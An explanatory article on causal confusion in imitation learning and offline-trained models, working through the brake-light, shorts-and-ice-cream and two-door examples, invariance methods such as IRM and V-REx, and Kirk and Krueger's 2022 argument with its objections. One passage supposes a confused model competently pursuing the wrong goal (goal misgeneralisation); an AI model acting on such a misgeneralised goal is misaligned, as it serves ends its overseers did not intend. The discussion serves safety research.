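# Causal confusion in offline-trained models and whether it limits scaled-up imitation learning

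## Offline training, imitation and causal confusion

Causal confusion occurs when a machine-learning model relies on features that accompany the right answer in its training data without causing it. This can go unnoticed while new cases resemble the training data. It matters when conditions change, and especially when the model begins to act, because its own actions can break the pattern its predictions depended on. The term comes from research on imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from demonstrations, such as recordings of a person driving. It has since been used in a debate about large language models, whose initial training is also a form of imitation.

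### Learning from a fixed record

Most machine learning rests on empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing model parameters that make the average loss on a given dataset as small as possible. The loss is a numerical measure of error. With n recorded pairs of an input xᵢ and a target yᵢ, a model f with parameters θ, and a loss function ℓ, the procedure looks for the θ that minimises

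(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This expression does not distinguish a feature that causes the target from one that is only correlated with it, so any feature that lowers the average is worth using. *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), treats this as the method's expected behaviour, because a model that ignored a useful correlation would be wasteful unless its designers had made it do so.

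An offline learner trains on a fixed dataset that its own actions did not shape, while an online learner acts and trains on the results. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because developers often retrain a deployed model on data that its earlier versions influenced. Offline data are usually much cheaper, and collecting them avoids the danger of, for example, testing a partly trained self-driving car on public roads.

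Behavioural cloning is imitation learning done as supervised prediction. The recordings pair what a demonstrator observed at each moment with what the demonstrator did, and ERM fits a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. The policy then acts in the demonstrator's place. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is an online alternative in which the learner acts, the expert provides the right actions for the situations the learner reached, and these answers are added to the training data.

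Pretraining a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) fits the same description. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Appending the token to the text produces the next state. Training the model to give high probability to each recorded token is then a special case of behavioural cloning, with the writers of the text as demonstrators. The training objective matches exactly, but the demonstrators are more varied. A driving dataset may come from a few people doing one job, while web text comes from a vast number of writers whose aims and knowledge are often missing from the text.

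### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two neural networks with the same architecture learn to drive from the same demonstrations. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard, while model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training loss, but only model B drives well on the road. The dashboard has an indicator that lights up as soon as the driver brakes, and model A has learned to brake when the light is on. Model B can't see the light, so it has learned to brake for pedestrians instead.

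The light is a nuisance cue, an observed feature that correlates with the demonstrator's action without causing it. A model can predict the driver's action well from the light alone. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver is braking in 10% of video frames, and that a driver who brakes in one frame is still braking in the next 90% of the time. If the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous one, the rule "brake when the light is on" agrees with the driver in 98% of frames. It is wrong only in the frames where the driver starts or stops braking, which contain nearly all the useful information about when to brake.

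New recordings of the same driver show the same regularity, so the rule also has a low held-out loss, which is the prediction error on recorded demonstrations left out of the training set. But it performs badly in rollout, when the policy's own actions determine what it sees next. The car starts with the light off, so the rule does not brake. The light therefore stays off, and the car never brakes.

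The story is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also produced the effect in games and simulated control tasks by adding the previous action to the input. In both the story and the experiments, extra information makes the policy worse, which is the telltale sign of causal confusion.

### Correlation and intervention

A graph with three nodes shows where the misleading correlation comes from. An arrow stands for a direct causal influence:

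light on now ← braking a moment ago → braking now

Earlier braking switches on the brake light and also tends to continue, so the light and later braking occur together although neither causes the other. Earlier braking is a confounder, a common cause that makes its effects correlate.

Observing that the light is on is different from setting it on. In the invented figures, the probability that the driver brakes now, given that the light is on, is 90%, written P(brake | light on) = 0.9. Suppose a mechanic wires the light to stay on permanently. Earlier braking no longer determines the light, so the arrow into it disappears and the light no longer helps predict what the driver will do. The probability of braking falls back to the overall rate of 10%, written P(brake | do(light on)) = 0.1. The expression do(X) marks an intervention, in which someone sets X from outside and its usual causes no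 longer determine it. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of an espresso machine, whose gauge is a good guide to the pressure in the boiler, although forcing the needle to zero doesn't change that pressure.

When a cloned policy drives the car, its own braking, rather than the expert's, controls the brake light. De Haan and colleagues model this change as an intervention on the input, and argue that only a policy that relies on the true causes of the expert's actions will keep working under every such change.

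Machine-learning researchers often describe the same problem as distribution shift, and two kinds matter here. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between training and use, but the relation between input and target stays the same. In concept shift, that relation changes, meaning the probability of the target given the input, P(Y | X). Kaddour and colleagues describe a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, the expensive one predicts a poor outcome. A model of recovery trained on this doctor's patients would face covariate shift at a hospital that assigned treatments on the same principle but had more patients on the expensive one. It would face concept shift at a hospital that assigned treatments at random, because the price of a treatment would no longer be related to the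 patient's health.

Which label suits the brake light depends on what X includes. If X is the light alone, the relation between X and the right action changes, because when the cloned policy drives, the light is off even in front of a pedestrian. A competent driver would therefore brake with the light off far more often than the recordings suggest. If X is the whole image, the right response to any given image stays the same and only the mix of images changes. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) take the second view in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. They argue that these failures are covariate shift driven by feedback from the policy's own actions, and that "causal" is the wrong word because the learner observes all the variables involved. Both views predict the same accident, but they differ on the remedy, since enough data could fix covariate shift over fully observed inputs.

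### Four sources of failure

The literature tends to run together four problems that respond differently to more data.

When the model observes both the nuisance cue and the true cause, as when the camera shows both the brake light and the pedestrian, more data can in principle remove the error. Spencer and colleagues note that behavioural cloning recovers the demonstrator's policy when the learner observes every relevant variable and has unlimited data covering every situation that can arise. When all relevant variables are observed, they attribute failures to finite data or to a class of policies too narrow to contain the expert's. In the driving example, the decisive frames show a pedestrian ahead and the light still off. They make up about 1% of the record, and with enough of them a flexible model can lower its loss further by using the pedestrian. The coverage condition is hard to meet,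 however, because a careful driver's recordings never show the car heading towards a pedestrian at full speed.

A hidden confounder is a variable that influenced the demonstrator but is missing from the model's input. Suppose a caregiver helping patients to dress always asks which arm is stiffer and starts with that one, but the recordings are silent videos in which the stiffness does not show. If the left arm is stiffer in 80% of recorded patients, the best prediction is "left arm first" with probability 0.8. In a clinic with the opposite proportion, the resulting policy will choose wrongly most of the time, and a million more recordings from the first clinic would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation, and its tests include a simulated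 dressing task. The paper attributes such gaps to privacy rules and incomplete recording, among other causes, and proves that in some settings the same demonstrations are compatible with both an optimal policy and the worst possible one. It helps to record the missing variable or something that reveals it, or to collect data by acting and observing the results.

Self-delusion is a sequence model's error of treating its own past actions as evidence of what a better-informed demonstrator knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) opens with an imaginary fast-food assistant that keeps insisting on cheeseburgers. In recorded conversations, an employee who names a dish has normally read the menu, so the statement is good evidence of what the kitchen serves. A model without access to the menu names a dish as a guess, then continues as if an informed employee had said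 it. A variable is again missing, but this error arises through the model's own output, and the paper explicitly distinguishes it from the confounding of observations. More recordings do not remove the error in general, because a model that predicts the recorded conversations perfectly would still make it. They can help only where the observations are rich enough to reveal what the demonstrator knew. Without such observations, the model has to treat its past actions as interventions, do(A), which carry no information about their usual causes.

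Finally, small errors can accumulate even without a misleading cue. A driving policy cloned from demonstrations steers slightly wide, reaches a part of the lane where the demonstrator never drove, steers worse there, and drifts off the road. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents this as the characteristic weakness of behavioural cloning. If the policy errs with probability ε per step on the expert's states, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε in the worst case, whereas interactive methods such as DAgger can keep it on the order of Tε. With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, Tε is one mistake, while T²ε is 100, which is a mistake at every step, so the worst-case bound guarantees nothing.

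More data can stop errors from accumulating when the model is expressive enough to represent the demonstrator. Rohatgi and colleagues describe an earlier result that, in this case, next-token training with the usual logarithmic loss brings the quality of whole generated sequences towards the demonstrator's as data grow, with no penalty for longer sequences. They also prove that when the model class does not contain the demonstrator, any objective that sums per-token losses can produce a model worse than the best available one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to sequence length.

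Real failures mix these problems. A nuisance cue may cause a policy's first mistake, after which the policy drifts into unfamiliar states where ordinary errors accumulate. Any of the four problems can produce good held-out loss with poor rollout performance, so that combination is weak evidence of causal confusion.

### Scaling, then and now

In 2022 Robert Kirk and David Krueger asked whether causal confusion would limit what they called the scaling paradigm. The paradigm starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls smoothly as its size, training data and training compute increase. They use "scaling hypothesis" to mean that these laws will continue to hold at sizes nobody has yet tried. Thepararadigm also includes the broader expectation that more static data, more compute and bigger models can produce generally competent AI, or at least a strong foundation for it, using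 only simple ERM losses and offline training. Kirk and Krueger described a much smaller round of fine-tuning as the normal step between pretraining and deployment, and left open whether it could fix a causally confused model.

Leading systems of 2026 go through much more than that. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the standard sequence as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning on further examples, then reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own outputs according to the reward they earn. Only the first two stages fit a static, external dataset. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers relied mainly on scaling up next-token prediction from 2018 to 2023, then shifted towards large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning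 to train its reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and credits its *GPT-6 Astra* to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

The division of computation between pretraining and later training varies. The software company Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on an unchanged pretrained model for its coding model Composer 1.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the model used more computation after pretraining than during it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that, for much smaller experimental models, the best share of a fixed computing budget to spend on reinforcement learning rises from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million.

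"Offline ERM" therefore describes one stage in training a current system, though the later stages start from what the model learned in that stage. Evidence from a model fresh from pretraining bears directly on whether offline training alone leaves a model causally confused, but not on whether any confusion survives the interaction that follows and limits the finished system.

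## The argument that more offline data will not remove causal confusion

Kirk and Krueger's 2022 argument starts from hidden confounders, which more data of the same kind does not remove. They argued that more varied data would not remove them either, and that the errors would appear once developers used predictive models to choose actions.

### The premises

Large offline datasets leave out much of what shaped them. For example, a web page rarely records why its author wrote it. Kirk and Krueger therefore assume that no model can reach zero training loss on such data. This matters to their argument because a model with zero loss might have found the true causal structure. As long as some uncertainty remains, ERM will use any correlated feature that reduces it.

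How well such a feature works depends on how common the hidden cause is in the places the data came from. Researchers call each set of conditions, such as one city, hospital or website, an environment or a domain. If the hidden cause is rarer in a new environment, the relation between input and target is different there, which is called concept shift. Kirk and Krueger argue that adding environments to the training data doesn't help, even if the new one is included, because ERM fits a single average relation to all the data. They think the problem could be solved either by matching the mix of environments in training to the mix in use, or by labelling each example with its environment so that the model can learn a separate relation for each.

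When a pretrained model runs as an agent, its actions change what it sees next. Kirk and Krueger expect this to produce conditions absent from the training data, sometimes too abruptly for further training to keep up. The model might then perform badly or, if the confused part is its representation of a goal, competently pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Letting models act to collect enough data would avoid the mismatch, but Kirk and Krueger think this could be impractical at scale, and dangerous if a model's action caused a catastrophe before anyone could retrain it.

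They thought causal confusion was likely to stop scaled-up systems from reasoning with human concepts, somewhat less likely to stop them from understanding those concepts, and less likely still to stop them from becoming highly competent, though likely enough to be worth considering. They count competence and understanding as capabilities and reasoning with human concepts as a matter of alignment, so this ordering implies that causal confusion is a bigger problem for safety than for performance. For example, a system might correctly explain what consent is but base its decisions on something that merely tends to accompany consent.

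The conclusion also depends on whether fine-tuning can correct what models learn in pretraining, which Kirk and Krueger considered the most important and most uncertain question. They expected pretraining data to contain misleading correlations, models to learn at least some of them, and deployment to bring changes that continued training could not fully adapt the models to. Even if every premise holds, the argument shows that offline training needs a substantial repair but leaves open whether one exists.

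Their opening illustration is weaker than the argument. They asked the image generator DALL-E 2 for a green stop sign in a field of red flowers, and in eight of ten pictures the sign was red. They suggested that the cause might be a training set in which stop signs are almost always red. A commenter proposed a more mundane cause, the way CLIP, the component of DALL-E 2 that matches text to images, was trained. CLIP learned to separate correct captions from those of other, usually very different, images, so it almost never had to tell a red sign on a green background from a green sign on a red one. The commenter expected that a small change in training, with more comparisons between similar images, would fix the problem. If so, a better offline dataset would have been enough.

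### Shorts, ice cream and sun

Kirk and Krueger's worked example has three yes-or-no variables: whether a person wears shorts (X), whether they buy ice cream (Y), and whether the sun is out (Z). The model predicts Y from X and never has access to Z. People in shorts buy ice cream on 90% of sunny days and 25% of cloudy ones.

The rest of the calculation uses two further assumptions that are not Kirk and Krueger's. The first is that people wear shorts on 80% of sunny days and 20% of cloudy days. The second is that shorts have no effect on appetite for ice cream, so the rates of 90% and 25% also apply to people in long trousers.

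Suppose that half of all days are sunny. Sunny days with shorts then make up 40% of the total and cloudy days with shorts 10%, so a day with shorts is sunny 80% of the time. This gives

P(Y | X = 1) = 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77.

For days without shorts the same calculation gives 0.38. A well-trained predictor therefore expects ice cream twice as often when it sees shorts. But a vendor who handed out free shorts to sell more ice cream would be disappointed, because shorts don't change the weather:

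P(Y | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575.

Taking everyone's shorts away gives the same 57.5%. The figures for other climates are as follows.

| Share of days that are sunny | Buys ice cream, seen in shorts | Buys ice cream, seen without shorts | Buys ice cream, if someone else decides the clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 27% | 31.5% |
| 50% | 77% | 38% | 57.5% |
| 90% | 88% | 70% | 83.5% |

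Kirk and Krueger's formula mistakenly weights the rates of 90% and 25% by P(Z), the overall share of sunny days. The identity for P(Y | X) requires P(Z | X), the share of sunny days among days with shorts. Under the assumptions above, their formula gives 57.5%, which is the probability of Y under an intervention on X. Their conclusion still holds because P(Z | X) also depends on the climate. The prediction for someone in shorts falls from 77% to 45% when only 10% of days are sunny.

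If we pool equal numbers of days from the sunniest and cloudiest climates in the table, half the pooled days are sunny, and ERM gives 77% for people in shorts. This is too low for the sunny climate, where the right figure is 88%, and much too high for the cloudy one, where it is 45%. Adding more days in the same proportions would not change this. Changing the proportions changes the figure but does not make it right for both climates. For example, with nine cloudy-climate days for every sunny-climate day, the figure is 55%.

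*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an even simpler example. One rule has an error of 0.3 in every environment, while another has no error in half of them and 0.5 in the rest. ERM picks the second rule because its average error is only 0.25, even though it does no better than guessing in half the environments.

The table also shows two separate problems that the argument tends to merge. The first is the change of climate between rows, which a climate label would solve because the model could learn each row separately. The second is that deciding what people wear is an intervention, unlike watching what they wear, and a climate label doesn't solve this. A model given the label for the sunny climate still predicts ice cream 18 percentage points more often when people wear shorts, although handing out shorts would change nothing. The gap closes only if the model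 observes the weather on the day. Kirk and Krueger treat environment labels and an observed Z as one remedy, but a climate label is much weaker than a record of the sun. They do point out, however, that a model with the true effect of shorts might predict ice cream less well and still be the better guide to whether to put shorts on people.

### The roots in invariant prediction

The formal background is research on domain generalisation, which aims to train a model on several environments so that it predicts well in one it has never seen. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) traces much of the difficulty to shuffling together data from different environments. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another. The difference is a clue that the pasture is not part of what makes an animal a cow, and shuffling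 the pictures together removes it.

They give a small example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The target Y equals X₁ plus noise with variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y from both inputs is

Y ≈ X₁ / (σ² + 1) + σ² X₂ / (σ² + 1).

In an environment with σ² = 10, ERM gives a weight of 0.09 to the cause, X₁, and 0.91 to the effect, X₂. With σ² = 20, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. ERM relies on X₂ because it predicts Y with less noise, but the weight on X₂ changes with the environment. If the model uses X₁ alone, the correct weight is 1 in every environment. If someone sets X₂ to a million, the ERM prediction rises to nearly a million, but Y does not change.

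Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this observation into a training objective. It looks for a representation of the input, Φ, on which one and the same classifier w is optimal in every training environment. With Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, the problem is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all w̄, for every e.

Solving this exactly is hard, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² for each environment. The penalty is zero when slightly rescaling the model's output would not lower the loss in that environment.

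Krueger had worked on a simpler condition before the 2022 argument. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, ask only that the loss be equal across environments. Their preferred version, V-REx, minimises

Σₑ Rₑ + β Var(R₁, …, R_m),

where β sets the price of unequal losses and β = 0 gives back ERM.

Both papers test their methods on Colored MNIST, handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues tinted red or green. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%, and V-REx 71.5% and 68.7%. A model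 given only grey images scored 73.0% in the test.

A rough calculation shows why V-REx stops relying on colour. If the loss were the error rate, a rule based on colour would have a loss of 0.20 in one training environment and 0.10 in the other, for a total of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025. A rule based on shape would have a loss of 0.25 in each, for a total of 0.50 and no variance. V-REx therefore favours the shape rule once β, the weight on the variance, exceeds 80. ERM would not choose that rule because it fits the training data worse.

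Krueger and colleagues also prove that equal losses can force a model to learn the causes of the target. The proof assumes that the model observes all those causes, that the environments differ through interventions on the inputs, and that the target is equally predictable at every input. In the linear case, three different interventions on each input are enough. The general theorem requires equal losses under every possible intervention on the inputs. A remark after the theorem gives an early version of the 2022 argument. Even with every possible intervention, ERM does not in general find the causal mechanism, because its solution depends on how much data each environment contributes. For example, ERM will use colour if almost all the data come from the two coloured training sets.

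Kirk and Krueger describe their version as a loose adaptation, and it drops an important assumption of the theorem, that every cause is observed. The shorts example hides one. From the sunny climate to the cloudy one, the buying rate falls from 88% to 45% among people in shorts and from 83.5% to 31.5% among all people. No prediction based on clothing is best in both climates, so invariance methods have no invariant predictor to find. These methods can still help in some cases with hidden variables. Arjovsky and colleagues included a hidden variable in some of their synthetic tests, and IRM still estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM. But Kirk and Krueger doubted that such methods would solve causal confusion in general.

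The guarantees also fit large neural networks poorly. The theorem for IRM covers linear models, and Arjovsky and colleagues tried and failed to extend it to nonlinear ones. The number of environments the theorem requires grows with the number of parameters in the representation, although two were enough in their experiments.

### Whether the invariance methods beat ERM

On realistic data, methods such as IRM and V-REx mostly do not outperform ERM. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test suite, DomainBed, and found that ERM, with modern architectures and careful implementation, matched the best published methods. No algorithm in the suite beat it by more than 1%. Krueger and colleagues then ran V-REx on four of the datasets. On three sets of ordinary images, ERM, IRM and V-REx scored within 1.4 percentage points of one another.

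On the fourth dataset, DomainBed's version of the coloured digits, IRM and V-REx lost their earlier advantage of about 50 points over ERM. ERM scored 52.0%, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%. (These figures are not directly comparable with the 17.1% above, because the suite averages over which environment it holds out.) The likely reason is how Krueger and colleagues chose the settings. They mark some of their earlier accuracies as tuned on the test set, but in this comparison they chose settings by performance on held-out data from the training environments, where colour still predicts the label. IRM and V-REx can discard a misleading cue if someone picks the right penalty, but that penalty doesn't improve performance on data where the cue is reliable, so this method of tuning has no basis for selecting it.

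Later comparisons give roughly the same result. For images from four locations, *DGSAM* (2025) reports averages of 47.6% for IRM, 46.4% for V-REx and 46.1% for ERM, with uncertainties of more than four points at single locations. *ERM++* (Teterwak et al., 2023) obtained larger gains by tuning ERM better, and outperformed the recent specialised methods on DomainBed. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still uses the original finding as its reference point and extends the question to models that combine several types of input.

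Researchers disagree about why. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, blame the theory behind the methods, which tends to assume many diverse environments or some knowledge of the target one. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, attribute it to the benchmarks. In the standard image benchmarks, a photograph of a dog and a painting of a dog both deserve the label "dog", so one classifier can be right in every environment and pooling the data does no harm. They prove that pooled ERM is worse than a model that also receives information about the environment when the relation between input and label changes from one environment to the next. The gain is at most the probability that the best pooled classifier and the best informed classifier disagree, and at least that probability with each disagreement weighted by the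 informed classifier's margin, the gap between its top two probabilities.

In the two-climate example, a pooled classifier predicts ice cream for everyone in shorts and for nobody else, and is wrong on 30.5% of days. A classifier given the climate does best by always predicting ice cream in the sunny climate and never in the cloudy one, and is wrong on 24% of days. The two classifiers disagree on 26% of days, mostly with low confidence. Using the climate lowers the error rate by 6.5 percentage points, which equals the lower bound.

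Zhu and colleagues' explanation is more useful for judging Kirk and Krueger's 2022 argument, which is about concept shift. If the benchmarks contain little concept shift, ERM's good results on them do not count against that argument. But the results do weaken the case for replacing ERM with an existing invariance method in large-scale training.

Arjovsky and colleagues anticipated part of this in an imagined dialogue between two students. When people label images, the label is a response to the image, so the relation between them is likely to stay stable and ERM has a good chance of working. When a model predicts one part of its input from another, the relation may run from effect to cause and can vary between environments. Next-token prediction is of this second kind, so success on labelled photographs is a poor guide to language-model pretraining.

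### Inferring the environment from context

Kirk and Krueger's strongest claim is that without environment labels, ERM can "never" learn a model free of causal confusion. This is correct for a model whose only input is today's clothing, whenever the weather matters. But language models have far more input, and the text so far can reveal which environment it came from.

Suppose the sunny and cloudy climates from the earlier example are equally likely, and days are independent within a climate. People wear shorts on 74% of days in the sunny climate and 26% in the cloudy one. After three days in shorts, the odds on the sunny climate are (0.74 / 0.26)³, or about 23 to 1, a probability of 96%. If the person wears shorts again on the fourth day, the best prediction for ice cream is 88%. If they had worn long trousers on the first three days and shorts on the fourth, it would be 50%. A model that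 ignores context predicts 77% in both cases. To use the context, a model doesn't need to be told which climate it is in, and it can still be trained by ordinary loss minimisation on a fixed dataset.

Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, turn this into a method and prove when it works. Each training sequence comes from a single environment, and the model learns to predict each example's target from its input and all the earlier inputs. With no context, the ideal model of this type behaves exactly like pooled ERM. As the context grows, its loss approaches that of a model that knows the environment, provided the context contains enough information to identify the relevant features. The guarantee for unfamiliar environments is narrower. It applies to a particular family of distributions, and only to environments that resemble some training environment more closely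 than they resemble any training environment with its two classes swapped.

The method needs training sequences that each come from one environment, though it doesn't need a label when it is used. Shuffled collections of single images lack this structure. Web text often has it, because the sentences of a document usually share an author, a subject and a website. One commenter on the 2022 argument similarly suggested that a model might learn from passages that are clearly from the forum Reddit to estimate how likely other passages are to come from there.

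So "never" is too strong for prediction, because a context-reading model trained offline can adapt to a change of climate. But it still has not learned the effect of do(X). After three days in shorts, the model in the example predicts ice cream with a probability of 88% if the person wears shorts on the fourth day and 65% if not, although the clothing makes no difference. If the model had chosen the shorts on those three days, it would also treat its own choices as evidence of a sunny climate. Ortega and colleagues described this self-delusion, which is possible only because the model can read context.

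### Objections from commenters, and the replies

The most developed objection in the discussion that followed came from a commenter who argued that models can learn about causality from text. People write about causes in scientific papers and in ordinary conversation, so a model that predicts their writing has to learn that correlation is not causation, as well as particular facts such as that the moon causes tides. The commenter added that people also get much of their causal knowledge from books, without doing controlled experiments themselves. With that knowledge and a smaller amount of reinforcement learning, a model might make reasonable guesses about the effects of its own actions.

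One of the authors replied by distinguishing a model's behaviour from its internal reasoning. The author thought models would probably learn to imitate human discussion of causality, which would take some causal reasoning, but was sceptical that they would learn it robustly. The author doubted even more that a model would use causal knowledge from text in its internal computations, but conceded that it might. The distinction is fair, because a model can produce the correct statement that shorts do not cause ice cream and still rely on shorts when it predicts. Experiments are needed to determine how far web-trained models apply what they have read about causes.

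When the commenter pointed to GPT-3's results on mathematical word problems, the author replied that doing well on one set of problems was different from doing mathematics robustly, and was more hopeful about models with external tools. The success of current systems has since undercut this doubt about mathematical ability, but those systems also train extensively on the results of their own attempts, so their success does not show what offline training alone could have achieved.

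Another participant objected that people learn what causation is by acting. Babies drop things and test their parents' limits, and language models have no such experience. The original commenter thought this experience mattered most for basic physics and much less for statistical relations among three or more variables, where people who have not studied the subject constantly make spurious inferences. That reply weakens the contrast with humans, and it also lowers the standard, since people who make the same mistakes wrote much of the text that models learn from.

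Another objection was based on compression. A model that predicts data well can encode them in fewer bits. On this view, misleading correlations are shallow patterns that compress the data only a little, and improving models will replace them with the true causal structure, which compresses the data more. In a milder version, a model would learn both the causal structure and the misleading correlations, and stay uncertain about which were real, much as people do. Kirk and Krueger had anticipated something similar and called it speculative, though they did not dismiss it.

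In the shorts example, with half the days sunny, it takes about 0.98 bits a day to record whether someone bought ice cream, or about 0.87 bits if the clothing is already known. A compressor that ignored the clothing would use an extra 0.11 bits a day, so compression favours keeping the correlation. If the record contains nothing else, compression also can't determine what the correlation means, because "shorts cause ice cream" and "something unseen causes both" can produce identical data. The objection gets stronger when the record covers more variables. In a corpus that also mentions sunscreen, umbrellas and crowded beaches, one hidden variable for the weather may take fewer bits to describe than a separate link between every pair.

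Another commenter made this point directly, arguing that a deep network can represent variables that nobody recorded, just as Gregor Mendel inferred hereditary factors he could not see. The authors replied that a model trained on static data could hypothesise such variables but could never determine which were right without environment labels or data from interventions. They added that Mendel had been able to intervene by breeding his plants, and the example does favour them. Their reply is stronger for decisions than for forecasts, because a hidden variable that improves forecasts may not help the model predict what would happen if it acted.

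Some commenters doubted that the missing variables would matter for safety. One gave as examples the web address a text was taken from and the memory limits of the computer a program was written for. Neither seemed likely to cause anything worse than poor performance. Kirk and Krueger's argument is weak here because they show that hidden variables can mislead a model, but not which ones would distort a concept that people care about. The claim about reasoning with human concepts depends on that.

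Another commenter called causal confusion a capabilities problem that even a superintelligent system would have to some extent. The authors answered that their claim was about the route to general intelligence. Scaling up static pretraining, they said, might produce models too confused to count as generally intelligent, and a system that did count would almost by definition not be confused. This fits poorly with their original ranking, in which confusion was least likely to prevent high competence. It also makes the claim harder to test, since any sufficiently capable system would count as unconfused whatever cues it used.

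A commenter observed that ERM can keep relying on a misleading cue even when the training data contain counterexamples, as in Waterbirds, an image dataset with misleading backgrounds. The commenter suggested solving that problem first. One of the authors expected more data and computation to solve most such cases. The 2022 argument is about the remaining cases, where the true cause is missing from the input or the model's own actions change the conditions.

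The discussion ended on the point the authors had been most uncertain about. One reader asked why a confused model could not fail early in fine-tuning, learn from the failures and stop being confused. The authors replied that continued training on the same predictive objective might only teach it the misleading correlations of the new setting. They thought it would be better to train the model on the consequences of its own actions in the setting where it would be used, but they did not know whether that would be enough.

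## What theory proves about learning to act from recorded behaviour

In the shorts example, a model that picks the clothing itself can mistake its own choices for evidence of a sunny climate. Theorists have worked out when such errors arise, what kind of data removes them, and when a learner can match a demonstrator who had information the learner lacks. Most of their results depend on what the recordings leave out rather than how many there are.

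### Two doors and a prize

Suppose a prize is behind door A or door B with equal probability. A demonstrator knows where it is and opens the right door 90% of the time. The recordings show which door the demonstrator opened, but not what the demonstrator knew. For an onlooker, the choice of door A is good evidence about the prize:

P(prize at A | demonstrator opens A) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

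An imitator trained on these recordings learns this relation correctly. When it has to act, however, nobody tells it where the prize is, so it copies the overall frequencies and picks a door at random. If it picks A and then reads that choice as a demonstrator's, it puts the probability of a prize behind A at 90%, on the strength of what was really a coin toss. The correct calculation drops the factors 0.9 and 0.1, because the imitator's choice did not depend on the prize:

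P(prize at A | do(open A)) = 0.5.

This is self-delusion. In the original version by Ortega and colleagues, the demonstrator never makes a mistake, so the imitator becomes certain of a prize whichever box it picks. They add that nobody can work out the effect of do(open A) without knowing the causal order. Suppose the demonstrator had opened a box at random and a host had then put the prize in it 90% of the time. The recordings would look the same, but the imitator would also be right to expect a prize 90% of the time.

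Feedback does not always correct the error. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If an imitator counts its own pulls as the expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is the best one, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull pays nothing, that result divides the odds by only 0.75/0.25 = 3, so a losing pull still doubles them. In two of three runs of 20 rounds, the imitator settled on a wrong arm. In one of those two runs, it pulled the same arm 19 times, although the arm paid out only five times. When the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm.

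The proposed remedy needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and is present during training. As in DAgger, the learner acts and the expert supplies the right action at each step. The loss depends on the probability the learner gave to the expert's action, but the sequence continues with the learner's own action.

Recordings cannot replace this expert. If the learner picks door B where the recorded demonstrator opened door A, the recording does not show what would have followed. Using another recording that starts with door B does not help, because the prize was probably somewhere else in that one. Ortega and colleagues point out that even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this problem. They leave the purely offline case as an open problem and expect any solution to need assumptions about the hidden variable.

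Requesting an outcome can also cause the error. Some agents are sequence models that predict actions from a desired final score. If most recorded high scores come from easy tasks, requesting a high score also makes the model act as though its task were easy. Training on model-written text can cause a similar problem, since the new model would learn the earlier model's mistakes as facts.

### Hidden facts that the history reveals

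In many tasks the hidden fact stays the same for a while, so a learner could discover it by trying things and watching the results. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) compares offline and interactive learners on such tasks. In one test, the learner chose among five arms and got feedback after each pull on whether the arm was the right one, but some of the feedback was false. Both learners could use the full history. After 2,000 rounds, the interactive learner matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The offline learner matched the expert in some settings, but in others it repeated its first choice indefinitely and was right in one episode out of five. A small change in the settings was enough to make it fail.

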